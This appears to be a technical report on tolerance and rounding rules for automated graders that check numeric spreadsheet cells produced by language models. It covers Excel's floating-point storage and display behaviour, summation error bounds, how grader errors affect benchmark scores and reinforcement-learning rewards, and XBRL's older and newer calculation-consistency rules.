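# Numeric tolerance and rounding rules for grading spreadsheet cells

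## What a numeric cell check compares

A numeric cell check is a short program that decides whether a number in a spreadsheet is right. It compares the number in a cell of a submitted workbook with the expected number, applies a rule for how far apart they may be, and returns pass or fail. AI developers run these checks in bulk because large language models can now fill in and repair whole workbooks, and reading thousands of finished files by hand would take too long.

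The expected value is the number a cell should contain. It usually comes from a reference workbook (some papers call it the golden file), which is a solved copy of the task. The rule that compares the expected value with the number actually in the cell is often a line or two of code.

### From a file to a verdict

In *Spreadsheet-RL*, Chi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to edit Excel files. After each task, a separate Windows server opened the edited workbook in Excel, recalculated it and saved it. The server then converted the values to a common form: text such as "250" became a number, a date became its Excel serial number, and an empty string counted as an empty cell. Finally, it compared the cells in the task's answer region with the same cells in the reference workbook and returned match or mismatch, with a debugging message.

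Recalculation is needed because a program can write a formula into a cell without computing its value, which leaves the file with no number to check. The workbooks submitted in *RubricCraft* (2026), a study of grading criteria for spreadsheet tasks, had no computed values, so every grader had to read a copy recalculated in Excel. *When Non-Adversarial Noise Hurts Learning* (2026), a benchmark for agents that revise their own skills, uses the free office suite LibreOffice for the same step. Chi and colleagues decided against LibreOffice because it lacks some of Excel's functions and handles others slightly differently. If a grader recalculates in a program other than Excel, that program might cause part of any difference between two cells.

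The grader reads the stored value, which is the full-precision number that Excel keeps in the cell and writes to the file. The screen shows the displayed value, which is the stored value after Excel applies the cell's number format. Microsoft's *Stop rounding numbers* explains that the two are separate and that Excel calculates with the stored one. *Excel, what’s occurrin’* (Hurst, 2025) gives an example in which two partners split a profit of £83, so each cell stores 41.5. With a format that shows whole pounds, each cell displays £42, but the total underneath displays £83.

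A grader that reads stored values never reads the £42. It also treats a growth rate shown as 5.4% the same as one shown as 5.37%, as long as the stored value is the same. Rounding becomes a problem when someone types the displayed 5.4% into another cell, because that cell then stores the rounded figure.

### Absolute and relative tolerance

Call the submitted number x and the expected value e. The strictest rule passes the cell only if x = e. Most graders allow some room, and *scBench* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents on gene-activity data from single cells, sets out the two common ways of doing so. An absolute tolerance is a fixed allowed difference, in the unit of the cell:

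|x − e| ≤ a

A relative tolerance states the allowed difference as a fraction of the expected value:

|x − e| / |e| ≤ r

(The scBench grader can also apply a floor, a ceiling, or a band with more room on one side than on the other.)

An absolute tolerance can only be judged by knowing what the cell measures. *SpatialBench* (Workman, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of biological data analysis, allows ±0.1 on a question about how concentrated a cluster of biological cells is and ±6,265 on one about filtering data, and neither tolerance would suit the other question.

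A relative tolerance works better across different units. In an example from *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), a benchmark of questions whose answers are almost all numbers, the right answer is 543 million and the model answers 543.1 million. The difference is about 0.018% of the expected value, so the answer fails at a tolerance of 0.0% and passes at 0.1%. The benchmark's headline scores use 0.0%. However, a relative tolerance allows larger errors in money terms as the numbers grow, and the formula doesn't work when the expected value is zero.

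### What hangs on the verdict

A grader can accept a wrong cell (a false pass) or reject a correct one (a false failure). These terms are clearer than "false positive" and "false negative", which much of the literature uses, because people use those terms in opposite ways. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty graders, Gupta and Joshi (2026) use "false positive" for rewarding an incorrect response. Accountants tend to mean the reverse. In *Excel Tips and Tricks #447*, Pay (2022) uses it for an error check that raises an alarm over a sound set of accounts, which for a grader would be a false failure.

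Rigid rules can produce many false failures. Gupta and Joshi report an audit of 226,000 responses, mostly to mathematics questions, that automatic checkers had rejected. The audit found that 38.5% of them were correct and had usually been rejected because of differences in language, formatting or notation.

In a benchmark, these mistakes affect the published score, and the size of the effect depends on how the benchmark combines its cell results. *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) reports two figures for most of its tasks: the average share of cells needing a change that ended up with the right value, and the share of tasks in which every cell of the workbook matched. If a model correctly makes all four changes a task requires but the grader wrongly fails one, the task scores 75% on the first measure, but on the second it scores zero, the same as if the model had done nothing.

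The verdict can also serve as a reward in training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task and receives a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Chi and colleagues gave a reward of 1 if all the checked cells matched the reference workbook and 0 otherwise. Their training method compares several attempts at the same task. *SheetAlign* (Wang, Gan and Qi, 2026) does the same, with four attempts by default. Each attempt's weight in training is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the spread of rewards in the group.

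If the reward is all-or-nothing and one attempt in four earns a 1, the average is 0.25, and that formula gives the successful attempt a weight of about +1.7 and the other three about −0.6 each. If the checker wrongly fails the good attempt, all four score zero and the model learns nothing from the task. A false pass is a worse kind of error because it gives the positive weight to a wrong attempt. Gupta and Joshi write that the method amplifies whatever the checker accepts. How much this harms a model depends on whether the model can learn to produce the accepted error.

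Wang and colleagues make the all-or-nothing score less strict by giving partial credit for correct edits, but they still use the same program as Chi and colleagues to compare workbooks. That program follows the conventions of an earlier benchmark, so a tolerance that one team picks can affect several other teams' results.

### The sample workbook

This report compares the rules using four cells from an imaginary company valuation. Each cell has an expected value, a harmless variant that a reasonable person would accept, and a wrong variant that they would reject. Money amounts are in dollars.

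| Cell | Expected value | Harmless variant | Wrong variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 48,213,467.38 | 48,213,467 | 48,209,000 (an invoice of 4,467.38 left out) |
| Growth rate | 0.0537 | 0.054 (typed from the display) | 0.0512 (wrong formula) |
| Value per share | 41.8862 | 41.89 | 41.50 |
| Balance check | 0 | 0.00000000745 | 250 |

The balance check is the company's assets minus its liabilities and equity, which should come to nothing.

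An exact comparison rejects every variant in the table. It produces no false passes but four false failures, so a workbook with the four harmless variants would score the same as one with the four mistakes.

No single tolerance works for all four cells. An absolute tolerance wide enough to accept the missing 38 cents of revenue also accepts the wrong growth rate, which is off by only 0.0025. A relative tolerance has to be at least 0.56% to accept the harmless growth rate, and at that width it also accepts the missing invoice, which is less than 0.01% of revenue. The harmless value per share and the wrong revenue figure are almost the same relative distance from their expected values, at 0.0091% and 0.0093%.

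### Where harmless differences come from

The smallest differences come from binary arithmetic. Excel stores numbers as doubles, a 64-bit binary format (IEEE 754) with 15 to 17 decimal digits of precision, and many ordinary decimal fractions have no exact binary form. Microsoft's *Floating-point arithmetic may give inaccurate results in Excel* gives 0.1 as the standard example and includes a short program that adds 0.0001 ten thousand times and gets 0.999999999999996 instead of 1.

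The odd figure in the last row of the table also comes from this format. A double has 52 bits for its fraction, so there are 2^52 equal steps between one power of two and the next. Because 48 million lies between 2^25 (about 33.6 million) and 2^26 (about 67.1 million), neighbouring numbers in that range are 2^25 / 2^52 = 2^−27 apart, or about 0.00000000745. If the two sides of a balance sheet of that size add up the same amounts in a different order, their totals can differ by one step, and the balance check then contains that difference instead of zero.

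Pay shows the same problem in a trial balance, the list of account balances that should sum to zero. The total came to −0.00000000094769. It looked fine at two decimal places, but the error check still reported a fault. Excel tries to remove such residues but sometimes fails. Pay recommends building a small tolerance into the check. *Getting your financial models right*, a guide from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), gives the same advice for financial models generally.

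Rounding by the author, who may be a language model, causes much larger differences. The author might enter revenue in whole dollars, copy a rate from the screen, or give a share value to the cent. Ordinary rounding moves a number by at most half a unit in the last digit kept. For the first three cells of the sample workbook, the limits are 0.5, 0.0005 and 0.005, and the harmless variants differ by less than that, at 0.38, 0.0003 and 0.0038. A grader can calculate the tolerance from the number of digits the author was supposed to keep.

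The error from rounding an input earlier in the model has no such limit. Suppose the workbook also forecasts next year's revenue by multiplying this year's by one plus the growth rate. The forecast is 50,802,530.58 with a growth rate of 0.0537 and 50,816,994.62 with 0.054. Every formula is correct, but the answer has moved by 14,464.04, more than three times the invoice that makes the revenue cell wrong. How far a rounded input moves a later cell depends on the calculation in between, so one has to work it out or measure it. *MedPhysBench* (2026), a benchmark of medical-physics calculations, sets its tolerances by measuring how far small changes in the inputs shift the answer, then adding a separate allowance for rounding the final answer.

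A value per share of 41.89 may be 41.8862 rounded to the cent, or it may be a model's full-precision result after an interest rate further up the sheet has lost a digit. It can be impossible to tell which from the number alone.

### Harmless for what purpose

Whether a difference is harmless depends on what the task asked for. Whole dollars are fine for revenue on a summary page. But a reconciliation is meant to show that two ledgers agree to the cent, so the missing 38 cents is what the reader is looking for.

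Benchmark designers judge this differently. Under the grading instructions in *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long data-analysis tasks, 22245 matches 22245.00 but 0.12 does not match 0.125, unless the reference answer states a tolerance. 41.89 fails under that rule. *AIDABench* (2026), which grades data-analysis files, has a tolerant mode for tasks that don't fix the exact layout of the output. That mode accepts numeric deviations up to 0.000001. If this is read as an absolute tolerance, the balance check would pass and the other three cells would still fail.

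In *MBABench-2.0*, a benchmark of financial models that agents build from scratch, Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026) reject a typed-in numerical result even when the value is correct, because a reviewer can't verify where it came from. The growth rate of 0.054 would fail under this rule at any tolerance. They also expect intermediate calculations to keep full precision, unless the quantity comes in whole units, such as headcount, or a contract or the task calls for rounding. The shifted forecast would therefore count as a small fault in the workbook.

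A wrong formula that happens to return the correct value, 0.0537, passes every numeric rule, including the exact one. Gupta and Joshi point out that deciding what a checker should reward is already a choice, since a correct answer reached through flawed steps is a false pass if the goal was sound reasoning.

The labels in the sample workbook are therefore based on the assumption that the task asked for four figures for a summary page, set no precision, and did not require live formulas.

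## How Excel stores, shows and compares numbers

Binary arithmetic can leave a small error in a balance check that should equal 0. Whether the error appears depends on how the author writes the formula. For example, an extra pair of parentheses around the same subtraction can change the stored value from 0 to 0.00000000745. A grader needs at least enough tolerance to ignore such errors, whose size depends on how Excel stores numbers.

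### What a double can hold

A double holds a whole number M multiplied by a power of two:

x = ±M × 2^e, where 2^52 ≤ M < 2^53

M therefore has 53 binary digits, or bits. The first is always 1, so the format doesn't store it. It uses 52 bits for the rest of M, 11 for the exponent and one for the sign.

One tenth doesn't fit this pattern, because 10 × M would have to equal a power of two, and no power of two is divisible by ten. Excel stores the nearest double instead. Python documentation's *Floating-Point Arithmetic*, a chapter in the manual of a widely used programming language, shows how to find it. Dividing 2^56 by 10 gives 7,205,759,403,792,793.6, which is the right size for M but isn't whole. Rounding it up to 7,205,759,403,792,794 and dividing by 2^56 gives 0.1000000000000000055511…, so the stored 0.1 is slightly too large. (Microsoft writes that storing 0.1 rounds it down by about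 2.8 × 10^−17. The actual error is upwards and about a fifth of that size.)

Each calculation can add more rounding error, because the computer keeps the double nearest to the exact result of an addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. The relative error of each operation is at most 2^−53, or about 1.1 × 10^−16, which numerical analysts write as u. Neighbouring doubles are 2^−27 apart near 48 million. Just above 1, they are only about 2.2 × 10^−16 apart, according to Microsoft's *Precision and accuracy in floating-point calculations*.

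Kahan (2006) explains in *How Futile are Mindless Assessments of Roundoff in Floating-Point Computation?* that a typed number with up to 15 significant digits survives conversion to a double and back. This works because neighbouring 15-digit numbers are at least one part in 10^15 apart, while neighbouring doubles are never more than about 0.22 parts in 10^15 apart. Writing a double in decimal so that another program can recover exactly the same double takes 17 significant digits.

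### Typing, showing, comparing and saving

Excel works to 15 digits when it accepts, shows or compares a number, but it can save 17. GRID's *Excel floating point arithmetic* describes this most fully. GRID makes a spreadsheet engine, which calculates workbooks without Excel and is supposed to get the same answers. Its developers tested Excel with chosen numbers and looked inside the files it saved.

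When someone types a number into a cell or a formula, Excel keeps the first 15 significant digits and drops the rest without rounding. In GRID's test, Excel kept fifteen of the sixteen sixes in 0.6666666666666666. For display, Excel rounds to 15 significant digits instead, so `=2/3` appears as 0.666666666666667. Comparison operators such as = and < also round both sides to 15 digits before comparing them.

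In GRID's main example, cell A1 holds 3300, B1 holds 0.0000000000005 and C1 adds them. Doubles near 3300 are 2^−41 apart, or about 0.00000000000045, so the sum rounds to the first double above 3300. Excel shows 3300 because the extra amount only begins at the 17th digit. The test `=(A1+B1)=3300` returns TRUE for the same reason. But the saved file contains 3300.0000000000005, so a grader that reads the file and tests for exact equality with 3300 will fail the cell.

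Kahan tested Excel 2000 and counted 27 different doubles that it displayed as 1 and treated as equal to 1. Some functions still used the stored number, so ACOS (the inverse cosine, which is undefined for inputs above 1) returned an error for the 22 doubles that were slightly above 1. ROUND used the displayed number.

A grader could compare numbers as Excel's equals sign does, by rounding both to 15 significant digits. That would fix the 3300 example but not the balance check, because 0.00000000745 rounded to 15 significant digits is still not zero.

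The stored value can also depend on which program saved the file. *LibreOffice Bugs*, a set of notes by the spreadsheet software developer SheetJS, records that Excel saves 0.1 + 0.2 as 0.30000000000000004, while LibreOffice rounds off the last few digits.

### Microsoft's explanation of the 15 digits

Microsoft's *Worksheet and workbook specifications and limits* gives Excel's number precision as 15 digits. Microsoft's *Last digits are changed to zeros when you type long numbers* says that Excel follows IEEE 754 and "therefore stores only 15 significant digits". Journal of Accountancy's *Bugged by Excel's calculation errors* (2014) gives a similar explanation. But the precision of an IEEE 754 double is fixed in bits, not decimal digits, and Microsoft's own article on floating-point arithmetic gives it as 53 bits.

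The tests contradict Microsoft's claim that Excel stores only 15 digits. In *Excel Math* (2023), a thread on Microsoft's community forum, one contributor put 1234.567 in A1 and `=A1+4.55E-13` in A2. Both cells displayed the same number to 15 decimal places, and `=A1=A2` returned TRUE. But MATCH couldn't find A1's value in A2, and `=SUM(A1,-A2)` gave a difference of about 4.55 × 10^−13, so the stored values differed. The contributor concluded, as GRID did, that the 15-digit limit applies to entry and display but not to calculated values.

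Excel's display can cause most of an apparent loss of precision. In an example from the Journal of Accountancy, the square of 111,111,111 is 12,345,678,987,654,321, but Excel shows 12,345,678,987,654,300. The nearest double is 12,345,678,987,654,320, so storage accounts for 1 of the difference of 21 and the display accounts for the other 20.

GRID's account is also incomplete. Its engine has to round intermediate results to match Excel in some financial functions, such as XNPV (the present value of dated cash flows), and the four behaviours above don't explain why.

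Excel keeps only the first 15 significant digits of a typed number and replaces the rest with zeros, which damages long identifiers. Microsoft's *Set automatic data conversions* gives the example of 12345678901234567890, which becomes 12345678901234500000 on entry. A 16-digit card number has its last digit replaced with a zero, although a double can hold every whole number up to 2^53 (9,007,199,254,740,992) exactly.

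A program that fills in a cell can avoid this loss. GRID found that a number set through Excel's automation interface keeps its full precision. An AI agent could store a complete 16-digit card number while the reference workbook, typed by a person, has a zero in the last place. A relative tolerance would accept this mismatch, but it would also accept wrong card numbers, since changing the last digit changes the number by less than one part in 10^14. Microsoft's *Keeping leading zeros and large numbers* recommends formatting such cells as text before entering anything. The grader can then compare them character by character.

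### When Excel turns a small result into zero

Microsoft writes that Excel 97 introduced an "optimization" for additions and subtractions that come out at or very close to zero, but it doesn't define "very close". GRID found the limit by changing inputs one bit at a time. The rule depends on the binary exponent of a number, which is the largest power of two that fits into it. For 3300 the exponent is 11, because 2^11 is 2,048 and 2^12 is 4,096. According to GRID, Excel does the following:

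1. It calculates the formula in ordinary double arithmetic.
2. It checks whether the last operation is a plus or minus with nothing around it. If parentheses or a function such as SUM enclose that operation, Excel keeps the result as it is.
3. It compares the exponent of the result with the exponent of the number to the left of that plus or minus.
4. If the result's exponent is lower by 50 or more, it stores 0.

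So `=3300+2^-38-3300` returns a small nonzero result, whose exponent is 49 below that of 3300, but `=3300+2^-39-3300` returns 0. Adding +0 to the end of a formula also stops the rule from applying, because the last operation then adds 0 to the tiny residue, and the result is not small compared with that residue.

The rule depends only on size, so it can remove a real difference. The formula `=(2^53-9)-(2^53-10)` should give 1, and doubles can represent every number in it exactly, but Excel returns 0.

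Older tests agree with GRID's threshold. In Kahan's count, subtracting 1 without parentheses from the 22 doubles just above 1 gave 0 for seven of them and a positive number for fifteen. The eighth double above 1 exceeds it by 8 × 2^−52, or 2^−49, which is the smallest difference that GRID's rule would keep. Lewis (2003) gave a slightly different rule in an early newsgroup post, saying that Excel returns zero when the two numbers agree to 15 figures. A test by Anderson in *calc*, a LibreOffice bug report, counts against Lewis's rule. Anderson subtracted 99,999,999.9999998 from 99,999,999.9999999, and Excel returned 0 even though the numbers differ in the 15th figure. With parentheses, it returned 0.0000000894. The exponents of the left operand and that difference are 26 and −24, which are exactly 50 apart, so GRID's rule also gives 0.

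Suppose A1 in the sample workbook holds total assets and A2 holds liabilities plus equity. Both are about 48 million, and they differ by one step, 2^−27. The exponent of 48 million is 25 and the exponent of the difference is −27, so the exponents are 52 apart and the near-zero rule applies if the formula allows it.

| Formula | Result in Excel |
|---|---|
| `=A1-A2` | 0 |
| `=(A1-A2)` | 0.00000000745 |
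| `=SUM(A1,-A2)` | 0.00000000745 |
| `=A1=A2` | TRUE |
| `=A1-A2=0` | FALSE |

The last formula returns FALSE because the subtraction is no longer the final operation. The residue survives, and Excel compares it with zero.

Subtracting liabilities and equity separately can also change the result. If the formula is assets minus liabilities minus equity, the number to the left of the final minus sign is assets minus liabilities, which is about the size of the equity. Equity of $6 million has an exponent of 22, so the gap to the same residue is 49, and Excel keeps the residue. This is a natural way to write the check, but it may return a nonzero answer in a small company's workbook and zero in a larger one's. The rule also doesn't apply to every total. The trial-balance residue that Pay describes came from a PivotTable, which adds up a list without a formula in the cell.

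This still happens in recent versions. In *Excel's puzzling behavior when seeing redundant parentheses or addition of 0*, Gopalakrishnan (2025) entered `=(4/3-1)*3-1` in Excel for Mac and got 0. With parentheses around the whole formula, the result was −2.22 × 10^−16, and an IF formula that tested for zero took the other branch. A Microsoft moderator reproduced this and attributed it to a change in the order of calculation. That explanation is doubtful because parentheses around the entire formula don't change that order.

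The moderator suggested testing whether the absolute value is below 0.000000001 (1E-9). That works for a calculation on numbers near 1, but Pay's residue of 0.00000000094769 would only just pass, and the 0.00000000745 in the balance check would fail. A fixed tolerance has to be chosen to suit the size of the numbers used to calculate the cell.

Recalculating in LibreOffice gives yet another result. The questioner in *CALC*, a thread on LibreOffice's help forum, found that LibreOffice Calc starts replacing small differences with zero at a gap of 49 instead of 50, and that parentheses don't stop it. The formula `=(A1-A2)` should therefore give 0 in Calc and 0.00000000745 in Excel. If one program calculated the submission and the other the reference, a grader with no tolerance could fail the workbook for this difference alone.

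### How errors build up in a long column

A single step is the smallest error a total can have, and long columns can do worse. Each addition multiplies the running total by a factor somewhere between 1 − u and 1 + u. If Excel adds n numbers one after another, the first number goes through n − 1 additions and can pick up n − 1 of these errors. Hallman and Ipsen (2022), in *Precision-aware Deterministic and Probabilistic Error Bounds for Floating Point Summation*, prove a limit for any order of adding:

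|error| ≤ (1 + u)^h × h × u × (|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ|)

Here h is the largest number of additions that any one input goes through. Adding n numbers one by one gives h = n − 1, while adding them in pairs, then adding the sums in pairs until one remains, gives only about log₂ n.

For 10,000 rows, h is at most 9,999 and the first factor is practically 1. If all the numbers have the same sign, the error can't exceed about 1.1 × 10^−12 of the total. If the sample workbook's revenue of $48,213,467.38 is the sum of 10,000 invoices, the error is at most about $0.00005. Adding in pairs would reduce h to 14 and the maximum error to less than a ten-millionth of a dollar.

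These limits assume that every rounding error is in the same direction. Hallman and Ipsen also derive a smaller, probabilistic limit by treating the errors as random with an average of zero. This limit grows with the square root of h. For 10,000 invoices of similar size, it is about $0.000001 and holds with 99% probability.

Columns of identical numbers can break that assumption, as Microsoft's example of adding 0.0001 ten thousand times shows. While the running total is between 0.5 and 1, consecutive doubles are 2^−53 apart, and 0.0001 is about 900,719,925,474.1 times that gap, so each addition rounds down by about a tenth of the gap. The total ends up at 0.9999999999999062, about 9.4 × 10^−14 too low. (Microsoft prints 0.999999999999996, probably a misprint for 0.999999999999906.) This error is more than four times the 99% limit for this sum, but only about a twelfth of the worst case.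 A column of equal monthly rents or depreciation charges could accumulate error in the same way, so the worst-case limit is safer for a grader.

### Cancellation

Summation errors are tiny relative to the total but may be significant relative to the cell that a grader checks. When a formula subtracts two nearly equal numbers, their leading digits cancel but their errors remain, an effect numerical analysts call cancellation.

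Doubles near 100 million are about 0.0000000149 apart, so Excel can't store Anderson's numbers exactly. It stores 99,999,999.9999999 about 0.0000000043 too low and 99,999,999.9999998 about 0.0000000063 too high. Each error is less than one part in 10^16, but the difference between the stored numbers is 0.0000000894 instead of 0.0000001, which is 11% too small.

The subtraction itself is exact, because the difference between two sufficiently close doubles is always a double (Sterbenz's lemma, which *Lord of the Precision, the Two Floats* (2026) uses to analyze arithmetic with complex numbers). The whole 11% error was therefore already in the stored inputs. *OFP-Repair* (2025), a study of how to repair such errors in programs, gives an example in which 3.14159265358973 minus 3.14159265358972 comes out about 2% too large, with only eight correct bits.

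Cancellation can also make a result entirely wrong. An example in the Python documentation adds six numbers, the largest about 143 trillion. Their exact sum is 0.0000000000008, but adding them one at a time gives −0.005, which has the wrong sign and no correct digits. No sensible relative tolerance would accept that result, although an error of 0.005 is very small compared with 143 trillion.

Much milder cases are common in accounts. The Journal of Accountancy found that `=22.26-21.29` returns 0.970000000000002. The near-zero rule doesn't apply because the result isn't close to zero. The error is visible within 15 digits, so even Excel's equals sign would treat the result as different from 0.97.

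### The smallest tolerance that covers the arithmetic

For a cell that adds or subtracts other cells, these limits give a minimum absolute tolerance:

a = 2 × n × u × S

where n is the number of inputs and S is the sum of their sizes, ignoring minus signs. Using n instead of n − 1 allows for the error in storing each typed decimal. The 2 is there because the submitted value and the expected value may be off in opposite directions. Basing the tolerance on S and not on the result means that it still works after cancellation.

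For revenue summed from 10,000 invoices, the tolerance is about $0.0001, or 2.2 × 10^−12 in relative terms. A balance check on two such totals needs about the same absolute tolerance, because each total can be off by $0.00005. When a cell's expected value is zero, as it is here, many graders add a small absolute tolerance to a relative one.

The growth rate needs a much smaller absolute tolerance. If each workbook divides one year's revenue by the previous year's and subtracts 1, the ratio of 1.0537 can be off by about 2 × 10^−12 in each. Subtracting 1 keeps the same absolute error but shrinks the result to 0.0537, so the relative error becomes about twenty times larger. An absolute tolerance of 5 × 10^−12 would still cover the difference between the workbooks.

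With tolerances this small, the sample workbook's balance check passes, but its other three harmless variants fail. The whole-dollar revenue figure omits 38 cents, more than 3,000 times the allowance, and the rounded growth rate is off by 0.0003. All four wrong variants also fail, so there are three false failures and no false passes. Even a one-cent tolerance on revenue, about ninety times the largest error the arithmetic can cause, would reject the whole-dollar figure.

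## Displayed figures that do not add up: the XBRL calculation check

Suppose three cells each store 1.4, and a fourth stores their sum, 4.2. If all four display whole numbers, a reader sees 1 + 1 + 1 = 4. Excel has rounded every number correctly and the total is right, but the column looks wrong by one.

Graders can run into the same problem, because some of them read displayed values. According to Collabora's *Export text files*, a help page for an office suite based on LibreOffice, exporting a worksheet to CSV, a plain-text format, writes each number as the cell displays it by default. If a cell holds 4.2 but displays 4, the file contains 4, and a grader that reads it can't recover the missing digit. Programs that read a Google Sheets file can choose whether to get the displayed value. In Google's example, a cell with a currency format returns either the text "$1.23" or the number 1.23.

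Suppose the reference workbook stores a total as 4.2 and displays it as 4. If an AI agent types 4 into that cell, a grader that compares displayed text passes it, but one that compares stored values with a small tolerance fails it. If the agent calculates 4.2 and displays one decimal place, the first grader fails it and the second passes it. A grader that adds up the displayed items gets 3, so it would reject even the reference workbook's total.

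When a grader compares displayed text, the tolerance depends on the number format. The sample workbook's wrong revenue figure of 48,209,000 differs from the correct 48,213,467 when both are shown in whole dollars. If both are shown in millions with one decimal place, both cells display 48.2 and the grader does not detect the missing invoice.

### How XBRL records rounding

Company accounts have the same problem, since they usually give figures in thousands or millions. Public companies in the US and Europe file their accounts as data in XBRL (eXtensible Business Reporting Language). Each number in an XBRL file is a "fact", labelled with what it measures, the period and the currency. It normally has a "decimals" attribute too. XBRL 2.1 (XBRL International, 2003) defines this as the number of decimal places to which the value is correct. A negative number counts places to the left of the decimal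 point, so −3 means the value is correct to the nearest thousand.

| Reported value | decimals | Range of true values |
|---|---|---|
| 10.00 | 2 | 9.995 to 10.005 |
| 10 | 0 | 9.5 to 10.5 |
| 777,000 | −3 | 776,500 to 777,500 |
| 436.749 | INF (infinite) | exactly 436.749 |

For a reported value v with d decimals, the range is:

v − 0.5 × 10^(−d) to v + 0.5 × 10^(−d)

The decimals attribute only describes how accurate a number is. XBRL International's *Precision, Decimals and Units 1.0* (2008) tries to correct the mistaken beliefs that it also scales the number or controls how software displays it. (The organisation has republished this guidance but doesn't currently endorse it, because the 2.1 specification has changed since.) The guidance also explains that INF is for exact values, such as a tax rate set by law. The percentage of a bank's loans in default comes from a division, so a bank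 that reports it as 34.43% should enter 0.3443 with decimals set to 4. Even an amount in dollars and cents may not be exact, for example if it is an average.

### The older rule: add, round and compare

XBRL also lets accountants and regulators define which figures should add up, such as gross profit being revenue minus cost of sales. Under the 2003 rule, software checks a total in four steps:

1. It rounds each item to the item's own stated decimals.
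2. It adds the items, subtracting any with a negative weight.
3. It rounds the sum to the total's stated decimals.
4. It reports an inconsistency unless the result equals the reported total.

XBRL International's *Requirements for Calculations 1.1* (2022) shows how a correct balance sheet can fail this check:

| | Actual value | Reported value |
|---|---|---|
| Debtors | €12,141,123 | €12.1m |
| Cash | €45,441,321 | €45.4m |
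| Current assets | €57,582,444 | €57.6m |

The reported items add up to €57.5m, so the software flags the total of €57.6m. Steps 1 and 3 don't help because the company had already rounded its figures before filing them. If the company had reported debtors and cash to the euro, the sum would have rounded to €57.6m and passed. The older rule works when only the total is rounded.

Correct totals of rounded items often fail the older rule. If the rounding errors are independent and uniformly distributed, the failure rate is 25% for two items and 59% for ten.

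According to XBRL International's 2008 guidance, the people who drafted version 2.1 didn't yet understand the problem in terms of ranges. The organisation later considered changing the rule but decided that the benefit didn't justify the cost of implementing it. It eventually wrote a separate specification, Calculations 1.1, and finalised it in February 2023. According to CtrlPrint, which sells reporting software, the EU markets regulator's reporting manual now requires companies to use Calculations 1.1.

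### The newer rule: check whether the ranges overlap

XBRL International's *Calculations 1.1* (2022), a late draft of the specification, replaces each rounded figure with its range of possible true values. The software adds the lower ends of the items' ranges and, separately, the upper ends to get a range for the sum. The total is consistent if its range overlaps the range for the sum.

For the balance sheet, in millions of euros:

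- Debtors: 12.05 to 12.15
- Cash: 45.35 to 45.45
- Sum of the two: 57.40 to 57.60
- Reported total: 57.55 to 57.65

The ranges overlap between 57.55 and 57.60, so the total passes. The actual value, 57.582444, lies in the overlap. A reported total of €57.7m would have failed, because its range starts at 57.65. The three cells of 1.4, each displayed as 1, pass too, because their sum could be anything from 1.5 to 4.5 and a displayed 4 stands for 3.5 to 4.5.

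Each item contributes half a unit of possible error and the total contributes another half. If n items and their total all have d decimals, the largest gap that passes is:

(n + 1) / 2 × 10^(−d)

For figures in thousands of dollars, the two rules compare as follows. The middle column again assumes evenly spread rounding errors.

| Number of items | Correct totals that the older rule rejects | Largest gap that the newer rule accepts |
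|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | $1,000 |
| 3 | 33% | $2,000 |
| 10 | 59% | $5,000 |
| 100 | 86% | $50,000 |

(The formula gives $1,500 for two items, but a gap between figures in whole thousands can only be a whole number of thousands.)

The newer rule never rejects a correctly rounded total, but it accepts more wrong ones as the list grows. Rounding errors mostly cancel out, so the typical gap with 100 items is about $3,000. A gap anywhere near $50,000 is almost certainly a mistake.

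Suppose the company in the sample workbook lists revenue by product line in thousands of dollars. The displayed lines add up to 48,213, but the displayed total is 48,209 because its formula leaves out the invoice for $4,467.38. The older rule flags this $4,000 difference. The newer rule flags it with six product lines but not with seven, because with seven it accepts a difference of up to $4,000.

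An overlap therefore shows only that the figures could be correct. XBRL International's 2008 guidance treated an overlap as undecided unless every figure was exact, whereas Calculations 1.1 counts it as a pass.

Other checks use even larger tolerances. XBRL US gives an example in which four quarterly figures in thousands add up to 266,000, but the company reported a total of −266,000. The XBRL US rule used a tolerance of 6,000, while the formula above would give 2,500. The difference of 532,000 is far larger than either.

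A spreadsheet grader rarely needs a tolerance this wide for sums. If it can read the items' stored values, it can add them at full precision and allow only for floating-point error. The overlap test is for cases where only rounded figures are available, such as when an agent copied them from a published report.

### Ties, truncation and adjusted figures

Rounding methods differ on numbers exactly halfway between two rounded values. XBRL 2.1 rounds such ties to the even digit, while Excel's ROUND function rounds them away from zero. Suppose three items are each 1.5, so their total is 4.5. Both methods round each item to 2, and the rounded items add up to 6. Rounding to even gives a total of 4, a gap of two units, while Excel gives a total of 5. Calculations 1.1 accepts both totals, because each range includes its end points and ranges that only touch count as overlapping.

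Some companies truncate figures, dropping the extra digits without rounding. A truncated 5,000 with decimals of −3 stands for any value from 5,000 up to, but not including, 6,000. XBRL International provides a separate mode for truncation, and the software has to use the same mode for the whole report. Truncation matters to graders because an agent might cut 41.8862 to 41.88, which is off by 0.0062, a larger error than rounding to the cent could produce.

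Accountants sometimes change a rounded figure so that the column adds up. In an example from XBRL International, three products have sales of $1,001,501, $1,000,501 and $1,002,501, for a total of $3,004,503. In thousands, the products round to 1,002, 1,001 and 1,003, which add up to 3,006, but the total rounds to 3,005. The accountant reports the first product as 1,001, which brings the sum to 3,005.

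The adjusted figure is no longer a correct rounding. It represents values from $1,000,500 to $1,001,500, and the true value is one dollar above that range. A grader with a tolerance of $500 would reject the cell, although a reader of the accounts would probably prefer the adjusted figure. If a task asks for a table whose displayed figures add up, the grader has to allow for this adjustment or check the column as a whole.

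Companies can also leave the mismatch alone. For earnings per share of 1.28 and 0.01 with a total of 1.30, the same document cites American guidance on preparing XBRL filings that recommends doing so. Adding hidden digits to make the values 1.284 and 0.014 may satisfy the older check, but those digits don't appear in the company's financial statements.

A failed check doesn't make an XBRL report invalid. XBRL International advises regulators not to require company reports to pass, because missing items can still cause false alarms. A person can review a warning before acting on it, but an automatic grader usually turns the result directly into a score, so its false failures matter more.

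### What ROUND does to later formulas

The ROUND function, unlike a number format, changes the value that later formulas use. `=ROUND(A1,2)` rounds A1 to two decimal places. A negative second number rounds to the left of the decimal point, so `=ROUND(626.3,-3)` gives 1000 in an example from Microsoft's *ROUND function*.

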